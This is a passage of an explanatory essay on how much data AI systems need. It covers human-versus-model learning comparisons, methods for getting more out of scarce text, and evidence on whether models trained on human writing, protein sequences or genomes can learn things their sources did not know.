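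The evidence on rewards is the weakest. Hunger, pain and curiosity steer a child towards useful experiences, and a built-in reward for novelty helps programs explore. Agent57, a system from DeepMind, used such rewards to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. But it needed billions of frames of play, so its success is little evidence that these rewards help systems learn from few examples.

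Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI whose views the post criticises, replied in the comments. He accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a car company's whole dataset. In the fair comparison he proposes, a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with unlimited videos and books, and then get 30 hours of practice in a real car. He argues that no known algorithm would learn to drive competently this way, because if one could, somebody would have used it, as it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

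The post's author conceded that some ideas are still missing, but gave a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That system would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's car computer. Nobody has built it, so whether it could drive that well remains a guess.

Byrnes also objects to counting only a system's interactions with the outside world. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, played 40 million games against itself to master chess. Even if later work showed that it could have learned the rules from a hundred real games and imagined the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important. A person who plays chess in his head stops attending to his surroundings, so mental practice takes time he could have spent on new experience. Byrnes does not find it plausible that people make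 up the difference through fast, unconscious simulation.

Both sides therefore think current systems lack something. According to the post, known ingredients such as world models and replayed experience should close most of the remaining gap, but they would require more computing. Byrnes expects that a method not yet discovered would let a human-level system train on about one gaming graphics card. The driving example supports his claim that something important is missing, but it cannot show how much computing the missing method would need.

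### Training on a child's share of words

A more direct test is to give a model roughly as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by age 13, or 10 million in a smaller category. Its organisers, Alex Warstadt and colleagues, reported that the first year's best models outscored models trained on trillions of words.

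Those scores came mainly from tests of grammar and basic language understanding, such as choosing the correct sentence from a pair that differ by one word. The winners would do badly on questions about law or medicine. Entrants could also train their models on the same words as many times as they liked. Many tried to imitate how children learn by starting the model on simple text, but this helped little.

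BabyLM suggests that much of the 100,000-fold gap comes from comparing models and people that have learned different things. A model needs trillions of words to learn rare facts and skills, but not to learn grammar. A large model has learned far more of these facts and skills than any person, so there is no human figure for how much data that breadth of knowledge requires. Patel's examples of robots and professional skills avoid this problem because the person and the machine are learning the same task.

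Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, came closer to a child's situation by training models on speech recorded in American homes. Cameras and microphones in the homes ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Princeton team collected the recordings. The researchers trained a separate model for each of eight children on the 6 to 27 million words spoken near that child, in the order the child heard them.

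Each model started with random parameters and no list of sounds or words. One part learned to sort slices of sound, each a fiftieth of a second long, into 512 types. Another learned to predict which type would come next. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds 15 times. The model for a girl they call Coral learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. By 24 months it had also learned nearly all of 649 common words, at about the same pace as Coral came to understand them, according to her parents' reports. Across the eight families, the timing of the models and children differed by an average of 22 days.

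The timing matches closely partly because Raviv and colleagues adjusted each model's training settings to that child's progress. They also compared two different abilities. Coral's parents reported which words she understood, while the model learned only which sounds follow one another and had no way to connect the word "cup" with the object. The model's training speech was also free of noise, because a program read the transcripts aloud in clear voices.

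The model also needed a lot of repetition. After each day's speech, the program replayed earlier material to imitate what the brain may do during sleep. Coral's model needed 25 to 30 exposures in total to learn well, and with five or fewer it learned hardly any words. Coral heard about 10 million words a year, so with repetition her model had processed about 500 million by the time she was two. To match that repetition, a toddler who hears eight hours of speech a day and sleeps for twelve would have to replay the speech during sleep at about 16 times normal speed.

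The model also failed with less speech. With 30 per cent of Coral's daily speech, or about 250,000 words a month, it learned only 80 of the 649 words, and with 10 per cent it learned none. Frank estimates that children who hear little speech hear 100,000 words a month, and they still learn to talk. So everyday speech contains enough information to learn sounds and word forms from scratch, but this method still extracts less from it than children do.

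### Getting more out of the same text

Developers usually train a model on most of its text only once or a few times, because new text has been plentiful and a model learns more from it than from repeated text for the same amount of computation. When the dataset is small, a model trained this way learns less from it than it could. When Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters once on 100 million tokens, its loss was 5.30. With 16 passes and better settings, the loss fell to 3.34. Language models therefore need so much data partly because developers have chosen to save computing power.

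Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023, using models of up to 9 billion parameters and up to 900 billion training tokens. They found that up to four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as the same amount of new text. In their formula, U unique tokens seen once and then repeated R more times are worth

U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

tokens of new text, where R* is about 15. Four passes are therefore worth about 3.7 times the original text, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times.

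*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the same text too many times makes models worse. The team used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computing. With the usual settings, the loss eventually rose because the models were memorising the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's formula cannot describe this rise. His team had noticed the problem and left most of the affected runs out of the fit.

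Kim and colleagues' first remedy was stronger weight decay. With weight decay, every update also shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. Patterns that recur across many pages survive better than the quirks of a single page. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models then did better again, and for models with N billion parameters the loss followed

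L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

By this formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the best that a model of any size could achieve, so adding parameters alone would barely help.

Their second remedy was an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. Each model starts from different random values and trains on the text in a different order, so it learns somewhat different patterns and makes different mistakes. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better together than the 3.43 that a single infinitely large model would reach. Kim and colleagues estimated that combining larger models, more members and better settings could match the best result of the usual method with 5.17 times less data. That estimate assumes infinitely many infinitely large models, and they extrapolated it from the models they actually ran.

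An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use as well as to train, since every member has to process each question. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and the small model kept 83 per cent of the improvement. In another test, they gave existing models further training on mathematical text. An ensemble that repeated 4 billion tokens did better than the usual method with 73 billion. This reduction in data is larger, but the models had already learned from a great deal of other text.

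Xu and colleagues added another technique to strong weight decay. At each training step, the model also predicts the next token from a copy of the text with up to half of the tokens hidden at random, so it cannot rely on recognising a passage it has memorised. They estimate that this has the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much unique data when the dataset has 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times as much when it has 100 million.

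Their work also shows how much such gains depend on the method used for comparison. Several teams had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, make better use of scarce data than ordinary models. Xu's team found the same at 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so the diffusion model no longer had an advantage.

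Q Labs, an AI research company, runs an open competition called Slowrun, in which entrants train models on 100 million tokens with no limit on computing. In March 2026 Q Labs claimed a tenfold gain in data efficiency from its own competition. However, entrants who compete for the lowest loss on a known test can fit their methods to that test.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) examines how to divide a limited amount of computation between larger models, more passes over the data and more ensemble members. With 100 million training tokens, an earlier method that keeps weight decay fixed reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ operations and got worse with more computation. The new method reached 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and just under 3.20 at 10²⁰. A loss of 3.35 means that the model is about as uncertain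 as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 3.20, the equivalent number is between 24 and 25.

Another approach uses the dataset to produce more training text. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds pairs of similar documents in the dataset, trains a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and adds the model's output to the training data. This is meant to capture what related documents have in common, which ordinary training misses because it treats each document separately. Yang's team tested the method on models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, with up to a trillion training tokens. In question answering, it gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times more unique data would have brought. It relied on another model, trained elsewhere, to find the similar documents.

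Even data with no human content can help a model learn from text. Dan Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, grids in which every cell changes according to a simple rule about its neighbours. To predict a pattern, the model had to work out the rule behind it. When it then trained on ordinary text, it learned up to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from scratch. Training first on ten times as many tokens of web text helped less.

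| Method | Scale of the test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four passes, Muennighoff | up to 900 billion training tokens | nearly as good as the same amount of new text |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles, Kim and colleagues | 200 million unique tokens | 5.17 times less data, as an extrapolated limit |
| Slowrun, Q Labs | 100 million unique tokens | tenfold, by the company's own account |
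| Hidden tokens, Xu and colleagues | 200 to 400 million unique tokens | worth about 1.3 times as much data |
| Planned ensembles, Baron and colleagues | 100 million unique tokens | loss of 3.20 instead of 3.35 |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang | up to 1 trillion training tokens | up to 60 per cent of the benefit of 20 times more data |

These gains cannot be multiplied together, because the methods overlap and the researchers measured them against different starting points. The largest claimed savings also come from the smallest datasets. A current training set of 30 trillion tokens is 150,000 times the size of the one Kim's team used. The team predicts its saving would persist with more data, but nobody has tested this at anything close to that scale.

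Getting more out of the same text takes much more computing power. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained on 200 million tokens should have 10 million parameters, and training it takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Training eight models of 300 million parameters each on the same text, with 16 passes per model, takes nearly 4,000 times as many operations.

Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when an ensemble becomes the best use of a budget. For U unique tokens, it starts to pay at about

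C = 14,000 × U^1.9

operations. For 30 trillion tokens this is roughly 6 × 10²⁹, more than a thousand times the largest known training run. The rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so it can only be a rough guide at that size. For 10 billion tokens of specialist text, such as medical records or writing in a less common language, it gives 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which large developers can already afford many times over. Ensembles are therefore likely to be useful for scarce kinds of data years before they make sense for a general model's main training run.

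## Can a system trained on human writing learn what its writers did not know?

A language model trained to continue human writing can in principle surpass the writers, because they often record things that they could not have predicted. In several experiments, models have outperformed the people whose work they learned from, mostly by combining what many people each partly knew. There is much less evidence that a model has learned something no person knew, and the best of that evidence comes from scientific abstracts.

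### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The imitation objection holds that a system trained only to reproduce human text does not need abilities that humans lack. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be harder than writing it, because a predictor has to work out in advance what the writer will put down. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factor each product to predict the primes that follow, and factoring is far harder than multiplying when the numbers are large.

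Tables of experimental results pose the same problem. Suppose a chemist measures the boiling points of some alcohols and lists them in order: methanol 65 °C, ethanol 78, propanol 97, butanol 118, pentanol 138. The chemist read 138 off a thermometer, but a model has to predict it from the earlier entries. If the model has learned only that such figures lie between 50 and 250, it gives the right one a probability of about 1 in 200, for a loss of 7.6 bits. If it has learned that each extra carbon atom adds about 20 degrees, it can narrow the choice to perhaps five values, and the loss falls to 2.3 bits. Chemists know this rule, but training would reward a model just as much for learning a rule that no chemist had noticed.

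*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a historical example. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night without working out the law behind its motion. A model that had to predict each entry in his journal would do better the more it learned about how planets move, including anything Brahe did not know.

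Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. A teacher may know that a certain pupil will add a half and a third and get two fifths, but she doesn't believe that answer herself. Similarly, a model can predict human errors without being limited by them.

One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that a model of realistic size, with a realistic amount of data, could ever predict that well. Yudkowsky had already granted that GPT models will not factor large numbers. Another commenter disputed his claim that predicting internet text is harder than being human, arguing that a brain also predicts its sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the imitation objection.

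His reply does rebut it, because the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. But the reward for a particular discovery may be tiny, because tables of boiling points or planetary positions make up very little of the text on the web. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that current language models are "not quite there yet".

### People against models at the models' own task

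In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to read random web text and guess each next token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same collection of text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

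Part of the gap arises because people are not used to predicting tokens. When the team counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. Models also learn to give probabilities rather than single guesses, so in a second game 54 people saw two possible continuations, one real and one written by a small model, and stated how confident they were in each. People also did worse on this measure than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This estimate is rougher because some players found the scoring confusing and people are often poor at putting numbers on their confidence.

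These results weaken the imitation objection, since even small models surpass people at the task they are trained on. They also challenge Branwen's view that a model must understand a text to predict it as well as people do. The smallest version of GPT-2 predicts text better than people do but writes much less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the likely ones and benefits from remembering vast numbers of names and phrases. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good predictor may still plan badly.

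A predictor in this game is also always given the text a person wrote up to that point, but when a model writes at length, its own mistakes become part of the text it continues. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, drawing on an argument by LeCun, described a chatbot's chess commentary that reports the capture of a queen still on the board. The chatbot then continues as if the queen were gone, and its later moves make less and less sense.

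### Averaging out errors

A model can outperform the people it learns from if those people make different mistakes from one another. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict, character by character, the text of games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They did not give the models the rules or a representation of the board. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games up to 1300 and a third on games up to 1500.

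The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only when the researchers changed how the models chose their moves.

A model normally picks a move at random according to the probabilities it has learned. If 40 per cent of players find the good move in some position and the rest spread themselves evenly over six bad ones, a faithful model plays the good move 40 per cent of the time. Such a model can't beat its best teacher. If it learned equally from k players, its average result is

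(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

where R₁ to R_k are the results that the individual players would get, and an average is never higher than its highest member.

A setting called temperature, T, changes this by adjusting every probability p and then rescaling so that they add up to 1:

new p ∝ p^(1/T)

At T = 1, nothing changes. At T = 0.5, the good move's share rises from 40 to 73 per cent, and at T = 0.25 it reaches 98 per cent. When T is close to zero, the model always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among its teachers.

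Voting can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Suppose ten experts each know a different tenth of a subject and guess at random on the rest. If every question has ten possible answers, each expert gets 19 per cent right. But on any question, the right answer gets 19 per cent of the combined vote and each wrong answer gets 9 per cent, so a model that always gives the most likely answer is always right.

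In the chess games, most of the gain came from a few positions where weaker players tend to blunder in different ways. For the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature to near zero raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, averaged over all positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

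The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes frequent mistakes, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500 and 2000 players. In positions common enough to compare, the 1500 group's moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. If most of the players a model learns from misjudge a position in the same way, a majority vote among them makes the error more likely.

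*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used simulated experts with different knowledge. It distinguishes three ways a model can surpass the experts it learns from: removing their errors, choosing the right expert for each question, and generalising beyond what any of them can do. Diverse data helped in these simulations too.

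Zhang and colleagues write that their chess result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. Their model played at a rating of about 1500, which is common among human players. The experiment supports the weak reading, in which a system knows more than any one of its sources, but only if those sources make different mistakes.

### Joining scattered facts

Facts that different people have written down can together imply something none of them wrote. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. He made the connection by reading, and a model trained on both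 sets of papers might make it too.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can combine separate statements during training to infer something that none of them says. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on statements of the distance between known cities and a city identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, and three are normally enough to locate it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. They also added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised.

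The training covered five hidden cities, Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with 5,045 statements for each. Afterwards the researchers asked each of ten trained models what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it reason step by step. On average, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. They also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 per cent when the other options came from neighbouring countries. Nobody could have leaked the answers, because the researchers had made up the numbers used as names.

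In another test, models saw individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but from the probabilities they gave, the researchers could still tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. Models that saw pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, could often write out the rule that linked them, in this case dividing by three and dropping the remainder.

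Giving GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt worked less well than training on them, and essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. This suggests the models drew the inference during training and did not just recall examples when asked. But the models struggled with more complicated rules, and did poorly when the examples came from two unnamed rules mixed together.

Later results are mixed. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to choose the riskier of two options. The training text never described this habit, but the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Mikita Balesni and colleagues taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the models did not write out intermediate steps, they did no better than chance at combining the two facts. They could combine an invented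 fact with one learned in pretraining. This may explain why Treutlein's models succeeded, since they had already learned where Paris is.

Treutlein and colleagues gave their models thousands of clues about each hidden fact and little else. The clues to an undiscovered treatment might appear in only a dozen papers among the trillions of unrelated words in ordinary training data. The experiments show that a model trained to predict text can learn a fact nobody wrote down, but the researchers already knew that fact.

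### Finding patterns across a scientific literature

In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues tested whether a system could learn something from scientific abstracts that their writers did not know. They trained a simple algorithm on 3.3 million abstracts about materials. It gives each word a list of 200 numbers and adjusts the lists to help predict which words appear near each other, so words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. The researchers then ranked materials by how close their lists were to that of "thermoelectric", a word for materials that turn heat into electricity. Some materials ranked high although no abstract had ever mentioned them together with that word, because they appeared near some of the same words as materials that abstracts did describe as thermoelectric.

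To make sure the abstracts didn't already contain the answers, the team repeated the analysis for many different years, each time using only abstracts published before that year. Materials ranked in the top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. A compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, one of the best thermoelectrics now known, was first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012. The analysis would have ranked it in the top five four years earlier.

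However, the test measures what researchers chose to study rather than what works. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans showed in 2023 that predictions of this kind improve greatly when the model also accounts for which scientists work on what, so some of the success may come from predicting what researchers will study next. Tshitoyan's team calculated that their ten best candidates should perform better, on average, than known thermoelectrics, but this is weaker evidence than making a material that works.

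In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested whether larger language models could pick out real neuroscience results from altered ones. They took abstracts from 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different but plausible result, such as activity in a brain region falling instead of rising. A model's choice was the version it gave the higher probability. Models chose the real abstract 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for 171 neuroscientists and 50 per cent for guessing. Among the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, 66 per cent were correct.

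The team looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. In a follow-up, they trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022, so its training data could not have included the 2023 abstracts. It performed about as well as the experts. The larger models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed, without the background and methods, so they were not just picking the more natural phrasing.

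In a 2025 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues applied a similar test to AI research, having a model predict which of two ideas had worked better in experiments published after its training data ended. GPT-4.1, further trained on past comparisons and given a tool for searching papers, was right 77 per cent of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64 per cent and human experts scored 49. Leading models without that training did no better than chance. The models could not use what they had learned about AI research in pretraining for this task until people trained them on thousands of outcomes.

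Predicting a result before reading about it goes beyond repeating the literature. But many results are what researchers would expect, and a model can predict those by learning what usually happens. An average of 81 per cent does not show whether the models also predicted any of the surprising results.

### Why a model may not say what it knows

Even if a model has learned something that people don't know, its answers may not show it. The model is trained to predict what a person would have written, so if nearly everyone holds a false belief, its most likely answer to a question about that belief is the false one, even when it has learned enough to correct it. Further training on human ratings can make this worse, because raters reward answers they think are right.

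Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to draw out what a model knows without any human labels. Their method has the model mark a set of claims true or false and then looks for the markings that fit together best. Take four claims: 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 + 4 = 14. If the first and third are marked true and the others false, a model that sees any three of the labels can easily guess the fourth, because "correct sums" explains them all. If the first and fourth are marked true, no simple idea explains the pattern. The score for a set of labels is

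U = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

The model gives each label a probability after seeing all the others, and α sets how much these probabilities count. The penalty for contradictions mainly stops the model from giving every claim the same label. The program starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score, and also some that lower it, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

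On school mathematics, a model trained on these labels was right 77 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for one trained on the correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 91 and 92 per cent. The most relevant test was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five people were right about 60 per cent of the time. The model reached 80 per cent both without labels and with correct ones. So writing contains clues that most readers can't use, and the model had learned to use them from text alone. The bloggers knew the answers, though, and researchers had collected these posts two decades earlier to study how men and women write.

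Wen and colleagues also built a task that the method could not solve. They counted every poem that mentioned the sun as preferred, and the method did no better than chance, because it finds only distinctions that already stand out to the model. Anthropic, where much of the team worked, adds in its summary that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into the prompt.

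In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of Wen's co-authors, later found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. They had a model label the examples, used those labels as examples for a second round, and removed contradictions. They could not reproduce the original results on two of the datasets with the published code, and on one of these, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to 46 per cent. They also found that the way the original study checked answers for contradictions on the misconceptions test could reveal which were right.

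Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have made the untreated model look worse than it was. In their own runs on the blog posts, the model scored about 75 per cent with no examples, compared with the roughly 65 per cent Wen's team had reported. This weakens the case for the method, but it also makes it more likely that the model had the ability, because simply asking was almost enough to reveal it.

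All these tests were easy in a way that matters for the strong reading. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder ones in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one of the two at random, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with it. They also used political statements that could be sorted by either truth or the speaker's leaning, training sets with almost no false examples, and questions with no objective answer. None of the methods they tested worked reliably. Most of them sorted the political statements by leaning even when the prompt asked about truth.

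A mistaken belief that nearly everyone shares is a distraction of the same kind. "What people believe" would fit a set of labels as well as "what is true", and it is probably more prominent in a model trained on what people wrote. The methods tested so far are therefore not a good way to find cases where a model has learned something that all of its sources got wrong.

### Which results support the strong reading

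| Result | Who knew the answer at the time | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | The writer of the text | Weak |
| Chess models rated around 1500 | Any stronger player | Weak |
| Telling men's blog posts from women's | The bloggers | Weak |
| Naming City 50337 | The researchers | Weak, though the strong reading needs the same mechanism |
| Neuroscience results from 2023 | The laboratories that ran the experiments | Strong only in part, since many results were expected |
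| Thermoelectric materials | Nobody, for materials not yet tested | Strong, but tested in hindsight and partly by what people chose to study |

The materials study comes closest to the strong reading, and it used an algorithm far simpler than a modern language model. It found candidates that nobody had proposed, but they answered a question people were already asking, in terms people had chosen. Newer models have also produced new mathematics, but their training included more than predicting text.

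## What have systems learned from data that people cannot read?

People cannot read a genome, so they cannot teach a model to do it. Yet models trained only on protein or DNA sequences have learned which parts of a protein touch, where genes begin and end, and which mutations are likely to cause disease. Biologists could check these results because they already understood the principles behind most of them. Researchers have also used such models to design new proteins and viruses that work. But protein models stop getting better at predicting the effects of mutations once they exceed about a billion parameters, and much smaller models that compare related species often do better.

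### How a model finds the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A person can tell almost nothing about the shape from the letters.

ESM-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, learned from tens of millions of natural protein sequences, without any data on the proteins' structures. The training program hid 15 per cent of the letters in each sequence, and the models predicted them from the rest.

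Suppose positions 15 and 90 touch in the folded protein and are held together by opposite charges. A mutation that makes both positive pushes them apart, and it rarely survives unless another mutation restores the attraction. In half of the protein's surviving relatives, position 15 is positive and position 90 is negative, and in the other half the charges are swapped. A model that ignores position 15 can at best give each charge at position 90 a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 1 bit, while one that uses position 15 can bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore rewards the model for linking positions that touch, even when they are far apart in the chain.

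Researchers find these links in a trained model by changing the amino acid at one position and recording how much the predictions at every other position shift. The pairs with the largest shifts are the predicted contacts. *recAMPLIFY* (2026), which tests protein models this way, counts only pairs at least 24 positions apart, because neighbours in the chain are usually close in space.

Biologists had known for decades that touching positions in a protein tend to change together, and by about 2011 they were using this to predict contacts. They usually used a Potts model, a set of statistical weights fitted to one family of related proteins. ESM-2 learned the same kind of regularity for many families at once, without being trained specifically to find it. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) tested how general ESM-2's method is by swapping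 the letters that stand for amino acids, as in a simple cipher. The swap does not affect a Potts model, which treats the letters as arbitrary symbols. On the protein ubiquitin, ESM-2 with 650 million parameters started with a precision of 0.737, against 0.316 for the Potts model, but fell below the Potts model after the swap. Larger versions of ESM-2 did not handle the swap any better.

The test suggests that ESM-2 relies on memorized patterns of particular amino acids and has not learned a general way to detect linked positions. But the test is harsh, since someone fluent in English couldn't immediately read an enciphered page either.

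Some of those patterns correspond to biological function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found features inside the model that match known functional sites, such as the place where a protein binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. Proteins lost more function in laboratory tests when a mutation switched off such a feature at more positions.

AlphaFold, the best-known AI system in biology, combines supervised and unsupervised learning. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, often after months of work on a single protein. The program also takes related sequences as input, and one of its training tasks is to fill in hidden letters in them. ESMFold, Meta's structure predictor, gets its information about contacts from ESM-2, but Meta still needed experimental structures to train the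 part that turns this information into a shape.

### Designing new proteins

In 2022 Robert Verkuil and colleagues at Meta used ESM-2 to design proteins and tested 228 of them in the laboratory. Of these, 152 met the team's criteria for success, which included dissolving in water, and 35 of the 152 had no significant match among known natural proteins. But a protein that dissolves may still do nothing useful.

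ESM3, a later model with 98 billion parameters, generated a new fluorescent protein. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former members of the Meta team, trained it on the sequences, structures and functional descriptions of billions of proteins. The researchers gave it a few of the amino acids that make a jellyfish protein glow and had it generate the rest. One design in the first batch glowed faintly. Starting from that design, a second round produced esmGFP, which is about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins but shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known one. This meets the strong reading, because no person knew the sequence and the protein works. However, fluorescent proteins already existed in nature, and ESM3 was trained on more than unlabelled sequences.

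### Genomes

Most of the human genome does not code for proteins, and biologists understand that part much less well. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built Evo 2 to learn from whole genomes. The model predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence from up to a million letters before it. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained one version with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion letters and another with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). The DNA came from more than 100,000 species, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

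Evo 2 saw only one human genome, the standard reference sequence, so it could not learn about harmful mutations by comparing sick people with healthy ones. It had to rely on how DNA varies between species. If a letter is the same in nearly every mammal, mutations there have probably done harm and died out. To rate a mutation, researchers compare two probabilities from the model:

score = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

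A strongly negative score means the mutation looks out of place. Brixi and colleagues tested these scores on ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories record whether mutations cause disease. For single-letter changes in the parts of genes that code for proteins, the two versions of Evo 2 came fourth and fifth, behind three more specialised models. Evo 2 came first for single-letter changes outside those parts, and also for insertions and deletions, which several of its competitors cannot score.

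The researchers also split the model's internal activity into separate features and checked what each one responded to. Some marked the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep in its messenger RNA, and introns, the parts they cut out. These features also marked the boundaries in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

Another feature responded to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled those pieces, so it was not just matching memorised viruses. The feature also marked some regions that standard software had not labelled as viral but that contained genes typical of prophages. These may be prophages that biologists had missed, but further work is needed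 to confirm this.

What Evo 2 learned depends closely on its training data. For safety, its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model's scores for proteins from viruses that infect people did not correlate with measured fitness.

Laboratory tests of newly designed DNA are better evidence that genome models have learned something useful. In bacteria, genes that work together often sit next to each other. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* therefore gave an earlier Evo model a gene's neighbours and had it write the gene. Some of these genes worked in the laboratory even though they had no significant similarity to known ones. In 2025, Samuel King and colleagues used Evo models, further trained on related viruses, to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced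 working viruses. One of these viruses used a DNA-packaging protein from a distant relative.

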